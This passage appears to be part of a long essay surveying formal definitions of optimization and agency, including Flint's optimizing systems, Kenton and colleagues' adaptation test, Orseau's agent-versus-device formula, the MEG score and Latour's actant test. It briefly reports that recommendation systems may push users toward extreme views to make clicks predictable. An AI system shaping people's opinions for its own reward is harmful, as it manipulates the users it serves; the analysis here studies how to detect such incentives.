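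Flint's target set is an attractor, a concept mathematicians used long before he wrote, and attractors are common. A commenter asked whether adding a large black hole to a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for a large black hole. Flint said yes, and conceded that his definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, also counts attractors as optimizers and describes agents as the more interesting class within them.

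Others prefer to narrow the definition. Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), interprets a goal as a *far-from-equilibrium* attractor. A ball at rest at the bottom of a valley is at equilibrium, so its resting place is not a goal, whereas an animal has to keep using energy to stay alive. This definition excludes the ball but not a candle flame, which burns fuel continuously and recovers its shape after a draft. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats recovery from disturbances as part of the goal-directedness of self-maintaining organisms, but requires anticipation as well for agency in the strong sense.

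There is some reason to take attractors seriously. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, studied four "creatures" in Lenia, a simulation in which patterns of active cells glide across a grid. They cut off all information from parts of the grid and released each creature in ten such environments, facing in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions, although they had no built-in mechanism for doing so and the simulation's update rule has no memory. Each creature is an attractor. A disturbance on its right side distorts its shape, and by the time the shape has recovered, the creature is usually heading further left, so its apparent caution is a side effect of the recovery.

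A result from control theory offers another way to tell a ball from a robot. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. It concerns entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a state is, and compares policies that can observe the environment with "blind" ones that cannot:

reduction in entropy ≤ best reduction by any blind policy + information the action carries about the environment

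In the post's example, a computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits, and a player types in a string. If the two match, the computer prints five zeros. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player wants to make the printout as predictable as possible. The printout starts with 5 bits of entropy, which a player who sees nothing can reduce to about 4.94. A player who sees one digit can reduce it to 4.85, one who sees two can reach 4.63, and one who sees all five can reach zero. Earplugs are a blind policy because they block noise without sensing it, while noise-canceling headphones have to pick up the sound to cancel it.

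A valley brings its ball to the bottom without any policy, so the theorem gives no reason to think that anything in the valley carries information about the ball. If a robot achieves more than any blind policy could, its actions must carry such information. But an outcome can be predictable without achieving the goal. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of someone who needs to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. Always staying at home makes the outcome perfectly predictable but never achieves the goal. The post therefore measures how close the outcomes come to a goal, and proves a similar bound with a correction term. Someone who nearly always achieves the goal in this example must have information about the weather.

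Both results partly distinguish agents from mere attractors, but they depend on first separating the policy from its environment, which Flint had hoped to avoid.

### How small is a small target?

Flint doesn't say how much smaller than the basin a target set has to be. Filan had used a bottle cap as a counterexample to earlier definitions, because a cap keeps water molecules in a small region but nobody thinks it is an optimizer. Flint replied that the basin is no larger than the target set in this case, since a molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A commenter then imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. If the bottle were in a sealed room, all the water vapor would eventually end up inside it. Applying Flint's description of the ordinary bottle, in which the basin contains only molecules already inside, would wrongly make this bottle a non-optimizer too.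 The best answer is probably that the basin consists of whatever starting points in fact lead to the target, regardless of what an analyst would choose, so the one-way cap does make the bottle an optimizing system.

They do choose the configuration space, however. A program that repeatedly sets an 8-digit binary number to zero takes 256 possible states to one, a reduction of 8 bits. With 64 digits the reduction is 64 bits, though the task is hardly any more difficult. Ana's flats raised the same problem for Yudkowsky's measure. The commenter who gave the program example suggested using the simplest adequate description of the system, but doubted that this would make all observers agree.

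Some goals have no target set. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible, for example, will try to go faster from any state. *Order-theoretic optimization* replaces the target set with an ordering of states, and optimizing means moving up the order. Flint worried that this definition would count every system as an optimizer, because one can always find some ordering that a system moves up. He was willing to consider it if it came with a measure of how tightly the ordering constrains what happens, which would give a score of zero to a system that ranks all states equally.

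A further difficulty is that entropy in a closed system tends to increase, so it seems that no closed system can go from many possible states to a few. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), answers that only part of a system can converge. When scattered materials become a house, the lost disorder has to be accounted for elsewhere. An agent can release it as heat or store it in memory by recording where things were. It can also use information it already has about the materials, in which case entropy need not rise anywhere else. Flint's examples can therefore still count as optimizing systems, but somebody has to say which part of the arrangement matters. For example, we call the sealed chamber where the house is built an optimizing system because we care about the house and not the warm air.

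### Answers without a path

Flint's definition requires a process that one can interrupt. Suppose a program has to find the lowest point of (x − 3)². It could move downhill, or it could use algebra to find where the slope, 2(x − 3), is zero and print 3. If someone corrupts the algebra halfway through, nothing brings the program back to the right answer. A commenter objected that the algebraic program still seems to be optimizing, and that the problem it solves does not involve time.

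One response is to divide the concept. *Selection vs Control* (2019) had already argued that people use "optimizer" for both selection processes, such as a search through many candidate answers, and control processes, such as a missile correcting its course on its only flight. Flint's definition fits control better. Another response is to look at a larger system. An engineer who needs the minimum will check the printout, notice a mistake and run the program again, so the engineer and the program together do recover from errors.

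The second response has a practical advantage when an AI system produces a complete plan in one go and then stops. Such a system would not be an optimizing system in Flint's sense on its own, but it could become part of one once people or other programs started carrying out the plan and fixing whatever went wrong.

### Optimization without learning

A later review of *The ground of optimization*, probably by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, argues that the paper's definition leaves out learning, which is essential to agency ("agency = optimization + learning"). On this view, an agent can steer many worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball that rolls to the bottom of its valley lacks this part of agency because it cannot learn about any other valley.

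The reviewer insists on this for a practical reason. If AI risk is the risk from optimizing systems in general, then it includes pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because the climate would be moving toward a higher temperature. These dangers need very different remedies. The reviewer also noticed that Flint's example of a system that optimizes without being an agent is a tree, which is not an AI system.

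Flint placed goal-directed agents inside the larger class of optimizing systems and did not say that every optimizing system is an agent, which resolves part of the disagreement. The rest depends on whether robustness can substitute for learning. Shah thought that the definition dealt with generalization mainly through robustness, since a system that copes with many perturbations must in some sense cope with many situations. But a robot could be robust because it has a separate instruction for each obstacle its designers foresaw. Until it met an unforeseen obstacle, it might do as well as a robot that learns, so a researcher who wants to tell the two apart has to try perturbations that the designers did not expect.

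Bacteria are a harder case than the reviewer allows. A single bacterium may learn very little, but a population can evolve resistance to a new antibiotic and so thrive in conditions that none of its ancestors had met. Anyone who denies that this is learning needs an account of learning that excludes it.

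## Agents as systems that adapt to consequences

Flint doubted that there is always a fact about which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing, but AI developers still have to decide which part to test, retrain or switch off. Three teams, each with members at DeepMind, have proposed formal tests that examine one candidate agent at a time. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the candidate would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests whether a goal explains the candidate's behavior better than a mechanical rule does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than chance a goal predicts the candidate's choices.

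All three tests start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting from the laws of physics and what is known of the thing's construction. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Physics is the easier way to predict where a dropped stone will land, but nobody could use it to predict where a hungry neighbor will go at noon. For that, it helps a great deal to know that she likes the noodle bar on the corner.

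Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a thing when doing so is useful for predicting it. This suits AI researchers, because they can ask whether a system has goals without settling whether it has experiences. But "useful" is vague, and the three tests make it precise in different ways.

### Changing what an action leads to

Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm, for example, charges a price because it expects that price to bring the most profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something else. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a system as an agent if it would change its policy after learning that its actions had different effects.

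Its main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

The model of this situation has three *object-level* variables, which record what happens in a single run: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism* variable, which determines how it depends on what came before. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be.

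An experimenter can intervene on variables of either kind. In an object-level intervention, the experimenter changes one run after the mouse has settled on a policy, for example by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left square, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. In a mechanism intervention, the experimenter changes every run from then on, for example by putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, so the mouse can learn about the change. Once the mouse has finished learning, the experimenter watches many runs to find out what policy it has learned.

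The procedure for identifying agents uses both kinds of intervention:

1. The experimenter takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, changes one and records whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow from the variable they changed to the one that responded.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, the experimenter checks whether the response continues when the object-level variable at the start of the arrow no longer affects anything else. If so, that variable matters for its own sake.
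3. The experimenter also checks whether the response stops when the object-level variable at the end of the arrow no longer affects anything. If so, the response was for the sake of its consequences.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, the experimenter labels the variable at its start a utility, meaning something an agent wants, and the variable at its end a decision.

At the original settings, a mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that goes left gets it with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese therefore learns to go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap and the mouse learns to go left. If the cheese stays on the right but the mouse slips to the opposite side three times out of four, it does best by setting off to the left, away from the cheese. The policy responds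 to the ice and to the location of the cheese, so there is an arrow from each to the policy.

If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The arrow from the cheese remains under this check because getting the cheese leads to nothing else in the model. That arrow disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, as the third step requires. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility.

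The third step excludes things like a pond that freezes more often when winters get colder. The pond responds to a change in the weather, but it would respond the same way if its freezing had no effect on anything.

Kenton and colleagues use the procedure to criticize an earlier safety argument. Recommendation systems may push users toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. A group including Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. A diagram of this design showed no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But developers usually build the user model from records of people's past behavior. If people reacted differently to recommendations, those records would be different, and so would the predictions and the policy the system learned from them.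 The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people's minds, which the original diagram did not show.

### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water as well as anything could. But it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

A thermostat is less obvious because it does respond to its surroundings. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room gets cold, and will leave it on as the room gets colder. It responds to the temperature but not to the change in its own action's effect, so it is not an agent under this definition. But the engineers would have designed the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat *together with the process that created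 it* does count as an agent. By the same reasoning, if a plumber had measured the pipe and picked a rock to fit it, the rock and the plumber together would count as an agent.

The definition gives a similar answer for many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding it for good results, and training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy. After training, they often freeze the policy, so it stays the same even if its actions start to have different effects. A frozen policy therefore generally fails the test, while the training process that produced it passes. Kenton and colleagues consider this result an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

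This is a good reason to study how developers trained a system when working out what it aims at. A frozen policy can still be harmful even though it is not an agent. As long as its actions keep having the effects they had in training, it may pursue the trained goal as effectively as a system that can adapt. Its inability to adapt matters only when those effects change.

### Adapting within a conversation

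Language models complicate the verdict on frozen policies because their behavior can change during a conversation while their weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. Suppose a language model controls a heater by typing commands and sees the temperature after each one. If someone rewires the heater so that "heat" cools the room, the model might switch to "cool" after a few readings show the room getting colder.

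Whether the model's *policy* has changed depends on what we mean by the word. The whole rule that takes any conversation so far and produces the next command is the same as before, but what the model does after it has had time to learn how the heater works is different. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any policy can be called adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behavior we count.

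The mouse example supports treating the early part of the conversation as learning. The mouse adapts its policy based on earlier runs, but the way its brain learns from experience may stay fixed throughout. If the mouse passes the test anyway, it would be inconsistent to fail a language model only because its weights are frozen. The thermostat still fails, because no sequence of temperatures would lead it to reverse its rule, so the test is not trivial.

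In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the same definition and treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has what they call functional agency if it acts toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They say that a thermostat cannot adapt and that a language model adapts through context without changing its parameters. They rank a robotic gripper that updates its parameters after failed grasps above both. They also say that language models represent only correlations between prompts and responses, while a driverless car models the effects of its steering and braking. That seems to underrate a language model that can try a command, see the result and try another.

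However, a system can adapt to context without passing the original test. A chatbot that becomes gentler when a user sounds upset may only be responding to the user's words, as the thermostat responds to the temperature. To find out whether the model with the heater switches commands because of their effect on the temperature, a researcher could disconnect the heater and let the model learn that neither command does anything. If it still switches whenever the room gets colder, it was not switching because of what the commands do.

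### Choosing and labeling the variables

The procedure for discovering agents depends on having the right variables. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure will identify being on a particular square as the mouse's goal. If a decision is missing, it will label that decision's immediate effects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and the abstract of the published version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

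The researcher also has to choose which variables to label as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, object that this choice is arbitrary. A researcher can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism labels, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. The same problem arises with a language model, because the researcher has to decide whether what it learned earlier in a conversation is part of its policy or its circumstances.

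Even with the right variables, the procedure is guaranteed to give the correct answer only if every agent always chooses what is best for it. A mouse that wanted cheese but never learned to allow for the ice would violate this assumption. The procedure also gives wrong answers in some situations with more than one agent. If a person and a robot assistant want exactly the same thing, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent. It can also miss an agent that gets what it wants only by changing how someone else behaves. For example, a parent who rewards a child for tidying up gets a tidy room only because the child learns to expect the reward. This is a serious gap because the procedure could fail to detect a system that used promises or threats.

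Finally, the experiments are often impractical. The experimenter must change the consequences of an action, make sure the system can detect the change, and wait for it to adapt. This is feasible in a software simulation, but much of it would have to remain a thought experiment for a system already at work in a hospital or a bank.

### An agent or a device?

Orseau and colleagues do without such experiments. They start from a record of what a system observed and what it did, and compare two explanations of it. On the *device* explanation, the system follows a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. On the *agent* explanation, it has a goal and usually takes the best available action for achieving it. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives:

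P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) ÷ [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

P(behavior | device) is a weighted average over many possible rules, and P(behavior | agent) is a weighted average over many possible goals. In the general version of the theory, simpler rules and goals get more weight, and each extra bit needed to describe a rule or goal halves its weight.

The paper's informal examples show why simplicity matters. Physics gives the simpler account of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, the description in terms of a goal is simpler, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and the policy network is a huge list of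 numbers.

AlphaGo's policy network passes this test but would fail the one that looks for adaptation. The agent explanation fits the network very well, even though the network is purely reactive and only maps each position to a move. If someone changed the rules so that the player with *less* territory won, the frozen network would keep choosing moves that surround more of it.

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula by moving a triangle around a grid containing walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices were all the rules that choose a direction based on the last move and the kind of cell ahead, of which there are about 280 trillion even without allowing for mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the formula favored the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. It also favored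 the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of a goal. When the triangle ran in circles, the formula favored the device explanation by more than 100 million to 1. It also favored the device explanation when the triangle followed the walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" was enough to explain that path, even though an observer might think the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

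Two other results show how much the outcome depends on which explanations are on the list. When the triangle moved at random, the formula gave a 0.92 probability that it was a device. Neither explanation predicted its moves well, but the formula had no third option, so it favored the one that fit less badly. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to the green one. The agent explanation was far more probable than the device explanation if it allowed for changes of goal, but less probable if it did not. A person who changed destination partway would get equally unstable results.

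The weights are also hard to choose. If a rule's weight depends only on the length of its shortest program, the agent explanation can never outweigh the device explanation by more than a fixed factor, because a device's program can include a planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also penalizing devices for computing time. But agents' planning would then go unpenalized, so almost anything might look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on complicated goals. This is sensible, but no observation of the system could show that doubling is the right amount.

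Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that the method does not work in very simple settings. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, "it goes right" is already as short as a description can be, so attributing a goal to the system could not shorten it. This objection seems correct, and watching the system go right a hundred times would not help, because "it always goes right" is hardly any longer. The test for adaptation works even here, since the experimenter can move the cheese.

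The other objection is that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it may classify accidental success as agency, as with the rock in the pipe. The rock is not a convincing example, because "it stays where it is" describes its behavior perfectly, so the device explanation should do at least as well as any goal. The objection is stronger for a complicated system that succeeds by accident, because a goal describes its behavior and no short rule does. Applying the formula to records from several environments, where the same actions have different effects, could answer this objection, but it would require the kind of experiments that the method otherwise avoids.

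### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the verdict with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal, expressed as a utility function U, than by assuming it chooses at random.

To predict anything from a goal, one needs to know how good the system is at pursuing it. MEG therefore considers every average utility that a system could achieve. For each, it takes the policy that achieves this average while otherwise being as random as possible, and so makes no further assumptions about the system. (Randomness here means entropy, hence the name.) It then picks whichever of these model policies best predicts the real one. If π is the system's actual policy and π* stands for a model policy, then:

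MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1 / number of options at D) ) ]

For each decision D, the formula takes the logarithm of the probability that the model policy gave to the system's choice and subtracts the logarithm of that choice's probability under random choice. It adds up these differences over all the decisions and averages the sum over the system's actual behavior (E_π).

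In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and heads toward it 80% of the time. There is no ice. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best model policy also heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the calculation is:

- Average for the model policy: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- Average for random choice: log 0.5 = −0.69
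- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable. The average for its best model policy is log 1 = 0, so the mouse's score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the model policies include those that do as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They add that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This would help safety researchers, who need to know whether an AI system reliably protects a backup or reliably destroys it.

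A later measure that Everitt worked on, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), does use negative scores. An agent scores 1 if it does as well as its own abilities allow, 0 if it does only as well as chance, and less than 0 if it does worse. An agent that fails to build the best tower because it is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1, whereas MEG would give less predictable choices a lower score whatever the cause.

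MEG has several other properties:

- It doesn't depend on the units of utility. Making the cheese worth 2 instead of 1 and missing it −2 instead of −1 leaves the score unchanged. If one inserted the utility function directly into an older formula for predicting choices, the same change would improve the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, as though it had become keener on cheese.
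- It is never negative, and its maximum grows with the number of decisions and options. Ten choices between two options allow a score of up to 6.93, so a score of 0.69 could mean perfect pursuit of a goal in one problem and very weak pursuit in another.
- It is zero if the system's decisions cannot affect the goal.

If researchers don't know a system's goal, they can choose the variables they suspect the goal involves, search over utility functions for those variables, and take the highest score. For the mouse and the cheese, only three possibilities matter: the mouse prefers having the cheese, prefers not having it, or is indifferent.

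### Testing MEG on a grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge. An agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off, while wind sometimes blows it toward the cliff. When they made the agent's policy more random, both scores fell close to zero.

They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal region while using the best possible policy. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. A good result on an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies achieve it. But when the program searched for a utility function, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behavior looked like the determined pursuit of a narrower goal than the true one.

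The search used a neural network, which may fail to find the best utility function. With one goal square, the utility functions it found scored 34.3 on average, below the true reward's 37.8, even though the best possible utility function must score at least as high as the true reward. In such cases, the program gives only a lower bound on the highest score. Larger problems might also need an impractical amount of computation. Although MEG can use a record of what a system did, computing it requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment.

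If a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, its MEG score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A system that steers toward a result next week must therefore also appear to steer toward some state of affairs tomorrow. This lets researchers look for signs of long-term goals without waiting for the outcome, but it also means that MEG cannot distinguish a system's goal from the means of reaching it. The icy mouse's decisions affect the cheese only through its position, so MEG would score the mouse at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues can tell the two apart by cutting the link between the mouse's position and the cheese.

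MEG also depends on the situations in which researchers observe a system. Two almost identical policies that differ in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating MEG under interventions, to distinguish real goals from ones that merely happened to fit the original situation, but they leave this to future work.

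### Every behavior fits some goal

A clock's behavior perfectly fits the goal of moving its hands the way it does, so any test based on the intentional stance has to exclude goals like this one. Orseau and colleagues give complicated goals less weight, and MacDermott and colleagues choose variables that leave out the system's own actions. Without the second restriction, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would be uninformative.

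In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) pair a goal with the environment that a system supposedly believes it is in. They call the system optimal if it makes success as likely as possible in that environment. They prove that every system is optimal for some such pair, so the problem is general. If the system's behavior is deterministic, there is even a pair for which no other behavior is optimal. For the clock, the environment could be one in which a single wrong movement of its hands makes success impossible forever.

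McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, and the new paper presents its result as a challenge to that approach. The companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, goes further and questions whether the approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. That seems too pessimistic. The clock's imaginary goal takes at least as long to describe as its movements do, so a test that penalizes long descriptions would not rank it above a mechanical rule. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a goal would often help explain a real agent, and they list the lack of any way to rank interpretations as a limitation of their framework. The theorem does establish that these tests can exclude systems only by restricting the allowed goals, and researchers have to choose and defend that restriction.

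Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take this further with hypothetical mice. One looks for cheese in a grid that has none, so nothing it does is better or worse than wandering at random. Another lives near a black hole and ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that such mice could count as pursuing the cheese or the black hole. However, MEG gives both mice a score of 0, because random choice is the only model policy when every policy achieves the same utility.

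Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but some more detailed version of the goal will always fit everything observed so far.

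They also point out that the calculation becomes much harder when several agents respond to one another. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's policy. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems is usually in this situation.

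Mistaken beliefs also make it hard to infer goals from behavior. Someone who walks to a shop without knowing it has closed looks like someone who wanted a walk. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that mismatches between a system's model of the world and its actual environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behavior. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects more broadly that if behavior is the only evidence for agency, it becomes the definition of agency. The paper proposes a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency, based on how a system processes information.

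Several researchers have therefore looked inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether one can consistently read a system's internal states as beliefs about things it cannot observe directly, and whether it acts optimally on those beliefs. This could explain the walk to the closed shop, but it requires a complete description of how the internal states change, which is easier to get for a small machine than for a language model. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard describe, instead trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. They counted models that had received rewards rarely as goal-directed and models that had received them often as not. Such a classifier needs no list of possible goals, but it relies on the assumption that rare rewards produce goals and frequent ones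 do not.

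## What a result on one test says about the other

Tests for goals are hard to run. A researcher may have to move the cheese and wait for the mouse to learn, try many other policies in the same environment, or look inside a neural network. The actant test often only requires comparing what people did before and after a system arrived. If passing the actant test were good evidence of a goal, safety researchers could save a lot of work. Putting both tests in causal terms, which MacDermott and colleagues already use for their goal-directedness score, MEG, helps show whether it is.

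### The actant test as a causal claim

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, one of several that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares, treats causes as handles. X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Latour's comparison of a carpenter with and without a hammer has this form, with X standing for whether the hammer is there. Write do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside, and B for the background circumstances. Then:

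X passes for Y if, for some x, x′ and B, P(Y | do(X = x), B) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′), B)

Y can be any variable, so nobody has to identify an agent first, as Latour's phrase "some other agent's action" required.

Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a triage program, which ranks patients by urgency, shortens waiting times. In this case the conditions are:

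- Only the researcher decides on which nights the program runs. Staff can't switch it on when they feel busy.
- Switching it on affects waiting times only through the program. The technicians who start it don't also help at reception.
- Nothing that affects waiting times influences the choice of nights. Tossing a coin is fine, but picking nights with extra doctors is not.
- The other causes of waiting times, such as the number of doctors, stay as they were.

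Latour's examples don't include such conditions, and without them the test can identify the wrong thing as an actant. If patients recover because they expect a pill to help, comparing patients with and without the pill would make the drug in it look like an actant. Giving some of them a sugar pill would correct the mistake. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a barometer's reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather. The barometer fails the test for the storm, but it passes for a sailor who stays in harbor after reading it.

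The background circumstances matter most when something else can take over the same role. Some genes have a backup that becomes active only when the first gene stops working. Switching off the first gene then changes nothing, but a geneticist who keeps the backup switched off will see a difference when varying the first gene. This explains how Latour's book can contain both a weak test and a strong one. Comparing the hammer with nothing excludes replacements, while comparing it with whatever else the carpenter would have used allows them.

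Effects can also cancel out. If the triage program saves ten minutes per patient but the hospital's new reputation for speed attracts enough extra patients to add ten minutes, switching the program off changes nothing overall. The program is still what Woodward calls a direct cause, because switching it off would make a difference if the number of patients were held fixed. It passes under the definition above, since B can include a fixed number of patients.

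Latour allows imagined trials without saying how far to trust them, and Woodward's account helps with this too. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but it may be physically impossible to change its pull without disturbing the oceans in some other way. Woodward argues that the causal claim is still sound because Newtonian theory predicts what would happen if only the pull changed. By that standard, an imagined trial is good evidence when a well-supported theory predicts its result, and poor evidence when the analyst has to guess.

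### Mediators in a causal model

The causal version of the test does not distinguish Latour's mediators from his intermediaries. Latour writes that nobody can deduce a mediator's effects from their causes, because the causes only offer "occasions, circumstances, and precedents" for other things to act. A mediator still passes the causal test, since a cause can make a difference without making the effect predictable. But an intermediary such as the telephone cable also passes.

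Measuring how uncertain Y remains after someone sets X would not restore Latour's distinction, because it would make a fair die an excellent mediator. When a puppeteer says that a marionette suggested a movement, the movement is surprising because the puppeteer had not considered it. A causal model needs a list of Y's possible values before the trial begins, so it cannot represent an outcome that nobody had thought of.

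This is a loss for sociology, but it matters less for deciding whether something has goals. A strong chess player's moves may surprise a spectator who can still predict who will win. Pursuing a goal tends to make the outcome predictable, so requiring unpredictable effects would not turn the actant test into a test for goals.

### Two mice that make a difference

Suppose the mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, there is no ice on the floor, and the mouse chooses its move by tossing a coin. If the cheese is on the right, changing the mouse's move from right to left makes it miss the cheese. The mouse passes because its move makes a difference to whether it gets the cheese. The researcher has to hold the cheese's position fixed to see this, because if the position varies at random, the mouse gets the cheese half the time whichever way it goes.

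MEG, which compares a goal's predictions with those of random choice, gives this mouse a score of 0. Any forecast other than 50/50 does worse than random choice. For example, a model that assigns an 80% probability to the mouse heading for the cheese gets an average log probability of ½ × log 0.8 + ½ × log 0.2 = −0.92, compared with −0.69 for random choice. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss a coin-tossing mouse, but they prove that a uniformly random policy scores 0 for every utility function.

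The score of 0 applies to the mouse and the coin taken together. If the coin instead counts as something the mouse *observes*, the mouse's policy is no longer random, because it always goes the way the coin indicates. A utility function that rewards following the coin would then give it a score of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A second mouse always goes left. It also passes the actant test, because when the cheese is on the left, making the mouse go right would make it miss the cheese. Its score for getting the cheese is 0, since it goes toward the cheese in half of the runs and away from it in the rest. But if the utility function rewards being on the left, the mouse's behavior is perfectly predictable and it scores 0.69.

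The second mouse's score is weak evidence that it wants to be on the left. In this grid the mouse's position follows directly from its move, so the goal fits as trivially as the clock's goal of moving its hands. A wind-up toy with a bent axle would also score 0.69. The test for adaptation can distinguish the toy from a mouse that wants to be on the left. If the floor were on rollers, so that setting off to the left carried the mouse to the right, a mouse that wanted to be on the left would learn to set off to the right, but the toy would not.

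Kenton and colleagues describe this as the difference between incidental and directed influence. They argue that only a system that would adapt can be said to be *trying* to influence something. They also doubt that Flint's idea of retargeting a system can locate the agent in a causal model, because "intervening on almost any node will change the outcome-distribution". This objection applies at least as strongly to the actant test, which requires only a change in the outcome.

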